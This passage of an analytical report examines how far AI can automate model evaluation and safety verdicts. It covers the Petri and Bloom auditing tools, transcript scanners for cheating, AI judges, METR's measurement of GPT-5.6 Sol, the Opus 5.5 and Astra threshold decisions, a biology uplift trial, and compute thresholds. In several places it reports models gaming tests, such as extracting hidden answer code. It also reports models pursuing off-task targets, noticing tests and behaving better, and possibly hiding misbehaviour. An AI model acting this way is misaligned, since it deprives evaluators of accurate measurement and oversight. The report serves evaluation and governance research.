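| Materials science | 4.76 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Clinical imaging | 2.38 | 2.99 | 3.60 |

The same two models wrote and rated the tasks, so these figures are weak evidence of validity. In materials science, even these models rated the human-written answers as easier to verify, although they scored those questions much lower for usefulness (1.49 out of 5).

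A loop of this kind also tends to accumulate errors, because it keeps the tasks that models fail, and a model will nearly always fail a task whose official answer is wrong. Suppose that 5% of drafts have a wrong answer, and that models fail all of these and 20% of the rest. The loop then keeps 24% of drafts (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), and about 21% of those (0.05/0.24) have a wrong answer, roughly four times the original rate. Both teams use a reviewing model to filter out bad tasks, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them.

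### Simulating the situation with Petri and Bloom

To build a test environment by hand, engineers have to write the files, tools and simulated people that the model will encounter. Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used in their experiments, has a language model improvise all of these. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) gives the hospital case as one of its examples, and an audit of it would run as follows:

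1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a paragraph that sets out the situation. An "auditor" model is to pose as a hospital administrator and plant a memo revealing that managers shut down AI systems that recommend expensive treatments. It should also create a configuration file through which the model under test could disable its oversight.
2. The auditor writes the target model's instructions, invents the files and tools, and plays the other people involved. If one approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another.
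3. A judge model picks out the important passages in the transcript, then scores it on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
4. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and improves the seed.

Anthropic staff spent more than an afternoon building a test of how much models rely on their written reasoning. A few months later, they rebuilt it in about 15 minutes using the Petri tool. Not all of the time saved was due to Petri, because by then they knew which design worked.

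Researchers still had to write the seeds, because the models of 2025 were good at varying a scenario that a person had written but poor at inventing realistic ones. Newer models may do better, but in a later study of harmful behaviour by agents, researchers at Anthropic still devised and wrote the scenarios before Petri ran them. Researchers testing for common concerns have less to write, because the current version of Petri, described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 ready-made seeds.

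Petri searches widely for bad behaviour, while Bloom, another Anthropic tool, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. A model reads a description of the behaviour and works out how it might arise. The model then drafts scenarios that could provoke the behaviour, an agent acts them out with the target model, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The usual metric is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. The team needed only a few days to produce evaluations of four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage over long tasks.

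To check that Bloom's scores reflect real behavior, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. This is a good result, but a model that follows an instruction to behave oddly is probably easier to detect than one that hides a tendency.

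The result of an automated test also depends on the model that conducts it. One of the planted quirks was an exaggerated and growing cheerfulness. With GPT-5 as the testing agent, the measured difference between the altered and the ordinary model was about one point, while with other agents it was about six. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the two models barely differed on this trait.

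When an evaluation measures what a model can do, engineers doing elicitation vary the prompt, tools, reasoning effort and budget to see how high the score will go. Since every attempt produces a score, agents should be able to run this search much as Chen's agents searched for training methods. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a structured protocol for such experiments, which could make them easier to delegate, but somebody still has to decide when the search has gone far enough.

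A harder problem for simulated environments is that models can detect that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Petri's auditor left many clues. For instance, when it played human users, it wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real users do. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added countermeasures, and the third version included an add-on that runs tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software.

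In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Its "realism win rate", which reflects how hard it is to tell an audit from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. An outside institute may find this approach hard to apply because the developer owns many of the materials. Better models won't solve that problem unless they can also simulate the materials convincingly.

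Once the environment works, running the test costs little. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) reports that one pass through its 75 healthcare tasks cost $119.65 to $353.89 with three of the agents tested, or $1.60 to $4.72 per task.

### Reading the transcripts

A pass rate can hide why an agent failed. UK AISI reads transcripts partly because an agent may fail through a software bug or a refusal, and neither shows that it lacks the ability. A success can also mislead if the agent found a shortcut.

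Few institutes could read every transcript in full. The research transcripts that Li and colleagues collected for a second experiment had a median length of just over a million characters. At six characters per word and 250 words per minute, a person would need about 12 hours to read a transcript of that length, though much of it is computer output that a practised reader would skim.

Evaluators write scanners, programs that search transcripts for a particular kind of event. Meridian Labs developed *Inspect Scout* for this purpose with UK AISI, to work with Inspect, the institute's open-source software for running evaluations. An engineer collects transcripts, reads some of them, and writes a scanner, which may be a text search or a question put to a language model. She then compares the scanner's answers with human labels for a sample and corrects the scanner until the two agree well enough.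 The scanner can then process thousands of transcripts in parallel.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a similar system to find models that cheat on tests. Because CAISI (2025) judged it infeasible to review every transcript by hand, three different models read each one alongside a list of known forms of cheating, the original score and the intended solution. Each rates its confidence that the model cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports the cases that average at least 5.

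Such systems miss a good deal when the evidence is sparse. For *HackBench*, Li and colleagues took 169 transcripts in which an agent had obtained its score by cheating, and asked models to identify the exact commands responsible. The median transcript had one such command among 264. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. Of the transcripts, 41 were natural examples that people had audited. In the other 128, a model had inserted cheating into honest work, so real cases might be easier or harder to find. Because every transcript contained cheating, the scores don't measure how often the same models would accuse an honest agent.

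### How far AI judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand for Bloom and had 11 models score them. Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings; 1 means they are identical and 0 that they are unrelated.) Agreement was closest for very low and very high scores, which matters most when the result is a count of severe cases.

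With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the better figure runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so the figure would probably be somewhat lower with another model or behaviour.

Anthropic reports that when the same Petri judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85. This inconsistency limits how accurate a single score can be. In classical test theory, a measure with a reliability of 0.8 cannot correlate above √0.8, or about 0.89, with the quantity it is meant to measure. Averaging several scores raises this limit and takes little extra compute.

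A judge can rank models well but score them inaccurately. Jin and colleagues compared their judge's scores with those of three specialists on dangerous chemical and biological content, who agreed closely with one another. The judge ranked models much as the specialists did, with correlations of 0.78 for how well models resist pressure and 0.63 for how usable their harmful answers are. But its scores were too high by 23.8 points on the first measure and 18.4 on the second, on a 100-point scale. The first error makes a model look safer than it is, while the second makes its answers look more harmful than they are.

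Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to compare models. An institute that wants to know whether a model has passed a fixed limit also needs accurate absolute scores, and has to pay specialists to establish them. AI can write most of the evaluation report. Bloom already ends by having a model summarise all the transcripts, but deciding what that summary shows about the evaluated model is a separate task.

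### What audits cost

Even widely used benchmarks can contain many errors. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software-repair tasks that specialists had already checked. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of the 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The selection effect described above would produce such a high share, because faulty tasks make up more of the remaining failures as models improve.

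Many tasks in other benchmarks are also faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI found faults in about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. In June, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) draws on an expert review of 50 tasks from BIXBench, a set of biological data-analysis problems. The reviewers changed the question, the answer or both in 17 of the tasks.

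AI helped with the SWE-bench Verified audit at least indirectly, because OpenAI used the models' failures to decide where to look. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* goes further by using language models to search for the errors. Its team manually checked the BIXBench cases where a model appeared to have found exactly the fault that the experts had corrected, and confirmed every match. A model can therefore find real errors in a benchmark, though this check does not measure how many it misses. *HealthAgentBench* combines the two approaches. Before accepting a task, its team runs several agents on it and reviews the transcripts, both by hand and with a model's help, for shortcuts and for questions with more than one defensible answer.

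The human part of quality control takes a lot of expert work. For the 138 tasks in *AgencyBench* (2026), 20 experts wrote the instructions, grading criteria and scripts. Four other experts then had to approve each task unanimously, and any disputed task went back for revision.

The formula from the first section, c + (1 − q), can be used to estimate roughly how much human time AI could save here. Suppose that a task takes eight hours to write by hand, that an agent can draft it with almost no human time, and that four people each spend an hour reviewing the draft. Checking then takes 4/8 of the original time, so c is 0.5. If 70% of drafts are sound, about the share in SWE-bench Pro, the human time per task falls only to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of what it was, a speed-up of 1.25 times. With one reviewer instead of four, the speed-up would be about 2.4 times, but only if that reviewer caught every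 error, which the audits give little reason to expect.

### Why human baselines stay slow

Many evaluations also require data on how well people do on the same tasks. METR, for example, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long skilled people need to do it. In the suite that METR published in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, so METR has to rely on estimates for the others.

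Somebody has to work for eight hours to measure an eight-hour task. Having three people do each of the 31 tasks would take at least 744 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, that would cost about $112,000, not counting people who give up. An AI company could easily afford that, but it would also have to find experts in the right subject who are free for a day or more and willing to work on a problem whose answer nobody needs.

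AI can advertise for participants, prepare their computers and analyse the results, but it cannot replace the participants when the aim is to measure human performance. Even letting them use AI would change what the result means. Measuring human performance also becomes harder as models improve, because a model that can do a day's work has to be tested on tasks that take people a week. A language model might learn to predict from a task's description how long people would take, but METR would need more than five measured examples to check whether the predictions hold for long tasks.

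### Models that test their relatives

In automated evaluation, a model often tests itself or a closely related model. In Li's experiment, Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and reviewed the benchmark. If a model makes the same error in all these roles, the error may never be detected, as with the shared errors in automated alignment research.

There is also slight evidence that judges favour models from their own developer. Anthropic ran Petri with every combination of five models as auditor and judge. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower misbehaviour scores than the other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. However, when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with a Claude-based agent in 2025, it found that OpenAI's o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's own best models, or better. Staff reviewed some of those transcripts themselves.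 Neither exercise would detect a judge that deliberately favoured its own developer's models and carefully hid it.

The usual remedy is to combine judges from several developers, as Anthropic did in its pilot study. This works for errors that the judges do not share. If the errors of each judge have variance σ² and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average of k judges has an error variance of

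σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.5, three judges reduce the variance by a third, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. Jin and colleagues add that agreement among models cannot replace agreement with experts. Judges from five model families agreed more closely on how well models resist pressure than on how harmful the models' answers were. Yet the study's main judge was further from the experts on resistance to pressure than on harmfulness.

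Human spot checks can find errors that all the judges share, but they work poorly for rare events. If reviewers read n randomly chosen transcripts that the judges passed as harmless and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A hundred clean transcripts give a limit of about 3%, so a set of 10,000 could still contain about 300 violations. For a behaviour that would be serious even if it happened once, reviewers would have to read far more. Spot checks are better suited to calibrating a judge on behaviour that occurs often.

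Anthropic has also given control of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will regard Petri's results as neutral. That removes one conflict of interest, but Meridian Labs still has to choose from existing models to act as auditors and judges.

### Evaluation engineers and research engineers

Engineers at AI companies and government institutes do much of the same work. They write code, build environments, run large numbers of agents and work out why the agents failed. They also share some tools. Anthropic built Petri on UK AISI's Inspect, UK AISI uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research, and CAISI's system for detecting cheating also runs on Inspect. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* begins with better ways to evaluate what models can do and how well aligned they are.

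A task with an automatic grader can be used to train a model as well as test it, because the grader supplies the reward. *AutoDataBench* (2026) examines whether agents can write such tasks. A target model attempts 24 existing tasks six times each, then an author agent studies the record of these attempts and writes a new task and a grader for it. AI companies have a commercial reason to automate this work, and public evaluators can use the resulting methods.

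Evaluators and research engineers at AI companies differ in some of their tasks. The engineers also train large models, which evaluators rarely do. Evaluators have to recruit people for baselines and work with specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that evaluations in those subjects take place in secure laboratories in coordination with governments, so an AI system may not be allowed to see the material. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that experts in a subject should decide what counts as finished, correct work, a judgement that requires more than programming skill.

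Faulty tasks are also often a bigger problem in an evaluation than in a training set. A company can often accept some faulty tasks among the many thousands in a training set, although faulty graders can teach a model to cheat. An institute that reports a result on 50 tasks may have to defend every one of them to a developer who disputes the result.

The overlap therefore supports the claim that AI will automate both jobs together, but only for the engineering they share. There is little reason to expect that building an environment for a government test will be automated later than building one for a training run. As AI speeds up that engineering, though, evaluators will spend a larger share of their time on baselines, expert review and disputes over validity, which will limit how much faster they can work.

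## Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

After an evaluation produces a score, someone has to decide what the score means. AI companies try to settle part of that decision in advance by setting danger thresholds, which are levels of capability at which stricter safeguards apply. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

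Getting from a score to a verdict takes several inferences. Suppose that a model passes 60% of a set of hacking exercises:

1. **Score.** The model passed 60% of the exercises.
2. **Capability in the test.** Were the exercises sound, and did the model solve them honestly?
3. **Capability with better elicitation.** How much more could it do with better tools, better prompts or more time?
4. **Real-world effect.** What could an attacker do with this model, against defended targets, that he could not do already?
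5. **Verdict.** Does that meet the threshold as written, and should the remaining doubt count for or against the model?

AI already does much of the work on the first two steps. The later steps depend increasingly on evidence nobody has collected, or on choices that evidence can't settle.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

Even the second step can change a result greatly. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own suite of software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

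METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but it also reported what happens under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Every row uses the same model, tasks and transcripts. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The results differ so much because, for a strong model, that point depends heavily on a few long tasks.

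A model's estimated time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. As an invented example, suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks without cheating. In 100 attempts at sixteen-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 50, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 20. Assume the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by a constant amount each time task length doubles. If the evaluator counts the cheating attempts as failures, the success rate on the long tasks is 50% and the time horizon is 16 hours. If the evaluator discards them, the rate is 50/80, or 62.5%, and the horizon is about 54 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is about 420 hours.

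Each rule suits a somewhat different purpose. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for estimating how much useful work the model will do, since nobody benefits from a leaked answer, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but models probably cheat more on tasks they can't solve. Counting those attempts as successes measures programming skill poorly, though someone worried about models breaking out of restricted environments might want to know how often Sol did so.

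An AI system could calculate all three figures in seconds, but somebody has to choose a rule until engineers fix the bugs, clarify the instructions and run the tests again. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so this work could reduce the disagreement, and an AI system could help with it.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on OpenAI-supplied scores from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, which fits METR's conclusion.

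METR had firmer evidence for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step along the existing trend. For Sol, METR had to rely on the trend instead of a measurement. This is reasonable for most models, but it works worst for models that break the trend, which are the ones a danger threshold is supposed to catch.

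### Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with a verdict on whether the model had crossed each of the company's thresholds. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. It therefore released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models.

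The CB-2 verdict rests largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below that threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. Anthropic believes these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human expertise. People had to decide which weaknesses disqualify a model and how large a difference counts as modest.

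Comparing models saves a lot of work and probably gives the right answer for any single release. Anthropic had also compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 in July. But small differences add up. If every new model were 15% more capable than the one before, and evaluators called each step modest, the fifth would be about twice as capable as the original (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.0). Somebody therefore has to check models against the threshold itself from time to time.

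Developers can also change the threshold itself. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms, describes how Anthropic changed its wording in 2026. The older text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer text concerns whether a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems to set a higher bar, because a model could help a competent team a great deal without replacing the best specialists. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to this threshold and to the one for automating AI research.

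Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was far from able to substitute for its scientists and engineers in AI research. It also said its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. Measuring this requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe.

The R&D Automation Index shows how much depends on the threshold's definition. If the 26% of work that Claude "led" in August took researchers no time, AI would only need to make the other 74% about 1.5 times faster to halve the total labour (0.74/1.5 ≈ 0.5). This is plausible, because Anthropic rated most of the other work as a close collaboration with AI. But halving the labour might not double the pace of development, because researchers also wait for computing power and for experiments to finish.

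Benchmarks are becoming less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post about Claude Opus 4.6, reports that one experimental setup achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a test where 300-fold corresponded to about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold, and the post criticizes the verdict for relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi similarly complains that the autonomy tests are saturated for the later model, so Anthropic is relying on "vibes". The critics have a point about the quality of the evidence, but the verdicts may well have been right. Sixteen people who use a model every day for the work in question probably know more about its limits than a saturated test can show, although they also work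 for the company that wants to release it.

Outsiders provided a partial check on Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators before release. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran five tasks. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit.

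Anthropic cites external testing as consistent with its own determination. However, METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic therefore made the determination itself, with the external tests supporting one of the inferences behind it.

### OpenAI's verdict on Astra

OpenAI reached the opposite kind of verdict in the same period. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

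On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this threshold. The company had a few days of preliminary test results and the opinions of experts. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. By 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, the company believed that Astra met it.

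OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the final decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

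This evidence is unusually easy to check, because an engineer can run an attack and see whether it works. But the first condition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system. Someone had to decide that these were enough, or that Astra met the second condition instead. Someone also had to decide how much an expert could set up before an attack no longer counted as being without human intervention. Both decisions seem sensible, and any error was probably on the side of caution.

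OpenAI's announcements use "we" throughout and name no person or committee responsible for them. *Path to Astra* also concludes that the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release. That conclusion deserves at least as much scrutiny as the Critical designation, because it serves OpenAI's commercial interests, whereas the designation brought delay and extra work.

OpenAI acted before it was certain. After the August announcement, it imposed stricter security controls, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

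The same test result can support opposite conclusions. OpenAI built a simulated version of a hacking test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI cites this as part of its evidence that Astra is its most aligned model yet. But two months earlier, METR had found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks that determining whether a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not give.

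### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Inferring a model's real-world effect from its capability is especially uncertain in biology, because an attacker needs practical skill as well as information. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that effect directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

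The participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks on five tasks that represented parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. After the trial, they combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might reduce the chance of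 success by about a quarter or more than double it.

The trial needs people and a laboratory because it measures the difference between what novices achieve with a model and without one, and a benchmark leaves out most of what determines that difference. A novice may contaminate a dish, or follow a wrong answer because she doesn't know enough to doubt it. Models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask what they were looking at. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

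The trial's participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, averaging 37 four-hour sessions each. AI could help plan such a trial and analyse its logs, but it can't make cells grow faster. Simulated novices wouldn't help much either, because their designers would have to assume in advance how real novices respond to a model's advice.

Even this trial was too small to settle the main question. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, having an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

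The result therefore supports more than one reading. It suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. But AI helped at almost every step, and both the models and their users are improving, so later models could still be a concern. Four successes against five may be too few to show much either way. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

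The scoring also involved judgement. After the trial, the team lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original requirement, citing experimental constraints. They did so before learning which participants had used AI, so they could not have deliberately favoured one group, but the change still affected how many people succeeded.

Such trials also take too long to inform most release decisions. This one ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026, after the companies had released newer models.

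### Why people still give the verdict

One possible reason is that AI lacks the necessary judgement. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested give this some support, since they recognised weak evidence but could not work out what to do about it. But they were tested on conducting research, and weighing a finished body of evidence may be easier. Anthropic already uses AI for something similar, in a section of its *Risk Report* headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Without a fair comparison of human and AI verdicts on the same evidence, it is hard to say how far AI falls short.

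Such a comparison is difficult because there is often no established right answer to check a verdict against. This explanation is better supported, but it applies much more to some thresholds than to others. In cybersecurity, a working attack from a model proves that the model can produce one. In biology, a trial takes months and gives an unclear result. For the acceleration of AI research, the answer depends on how fast research would have gone without the model, which can't be observed.

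Acting on a verdict can also make the verdict hard to check. If a company decides a model is above a threshold, adds safeguards, and sees no attack, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to matter. There are also few verdicts, perhaps a few dozen across all companies and types of risk. An AI system trained on them would mostly learn to reproduce the companies' habits, including any mistakes they share.

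The third reason is that someone would have to answer for the verdict even if AI judged perfectly. This need not take long, since an executive could sign in a minute what AI had spent a week preparing. The slow part is understanding the evidence well enough to take responsibility for it, which is a form of checking.

Most of the human time therefore seems to be due to missing ground truth and the effort of checking. Even without those problems, some human role would remain because someone has to be responsible for the decision. Anthropic's judgment that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is low requires similar reasoning, so slow threshold decisions do not make governance lag behind alignment research in automation.

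### Forecasts and fixed rules

Someone who favours more automation could reply that a company doesn't need a verdict in every case. It could have a forecasting model estimate the probability *p* that a new model is dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards, and then apply a rule that people had agreed in advance. Let *C* be the cost of imposing the safeguards unnecessarily and *L* the loss from omitting them when they are needed. Imposing them has the lower expected cost when

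p > C / (C + L)

If the loss would be 100 times the cost of acting, the company should act once p, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds about 1%. It could then act well before it was confident of the danger, as OpenAI did in August.

OpenAI has used an even simpler rule. *Strengthening cyber resilience* says the company was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, one below Critical. This rule removes the need to settle every doubtful case, but its false positives burden users. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to obstruct some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

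The evidence on forecasting is less encouraging. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated that AI would more than double the share of participants completing the core tasks, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. Hong's team had planned the trial around figures even higher than these forecasts. The actual figures were 6.6% for the internet group and 5.2% for the AI group. This is a single trial, and all the forecasters were human. AI forecasters could do better, but researchers would need many more completed trials to find out.

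AI could also make the existing arguments more consistent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, with conclusions such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". A model could turn these phrases into probabilities, check whether they are consistent, and show which assumption most affects the combined figure. That figure would still be no more reliable than the estimates that went into it.

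People would also have to agree on C and L, and the company's answer may differ from the public's. For example, if L is 100 times C but the company expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, it has an incentive to wait until p reaches about 9%. An automated rule would apply that preference as reliably as a better one, which is a reason to have someone outside the company check it.

### What auditors would have to sign

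*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for such outside checks. Independent auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and would compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety, so an auditor could ask who decided that Astra was Critical and what information they had.

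Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they recommend as a baseline, matches current best practice. At the next level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

METR's report on Sol shows how far current practice is from that. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, and that the two had informally agreed to limit the review to confidentiality and intellectual property. But METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

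Under the proposal, auditors would need deep expertise and freedom from commercial and political influence. They would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and the AI industry. Brundage and colleagues also recommend accrediting auditors and creating a supervisory body that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

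None of their eight design principles requires a named person to sign the verdict. The principles place responsibility mainly on auditing organisations and recommend automating audit procedures wherever feasible. An AI system could therefore do most of an audit without breaking these principles, if an accountable organisation with real experts took responsibility for the conclusion. A law requiring a personal signature would be stricter, but it would add little unless the signatory had the time and access to check the work.

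AI may allow some audits that companies would otherwise refuse. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive for a company to share directly. The auditor would then rely on a summary of documents she could not read, and the model that wrote it might come from the company she was auditing. She could test the system beforehand on documents with known contents, but she would still need assurance that the same system, unaltered, had read the real ones.

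## Counting the compute used to train a model

Lawmakers who wanted to gauge a model's capabilities before it exists chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can calculate this number while still planning the training run.

A computer can easily add up the operations used in training, but it is much harder to decide which operations belong in the total or to obtain the records an outsider would need to check it.

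### The thresholds and the reasons for them

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer also has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the changes described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mostly postpone rules for high-risk systems and appear to leave this threshold unchanged.

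California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain why regulators find compute attractive in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers usually know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will exceed the threshold. Outsiders can in principle check how much compute was used without seeing the model, and a high threshold spares small developers, who could not afford that much compute.

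Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute, and they can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer during use, which doesn't count towards the training total. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. The Commission could still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact justified it.

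### Two ways to calculate the total

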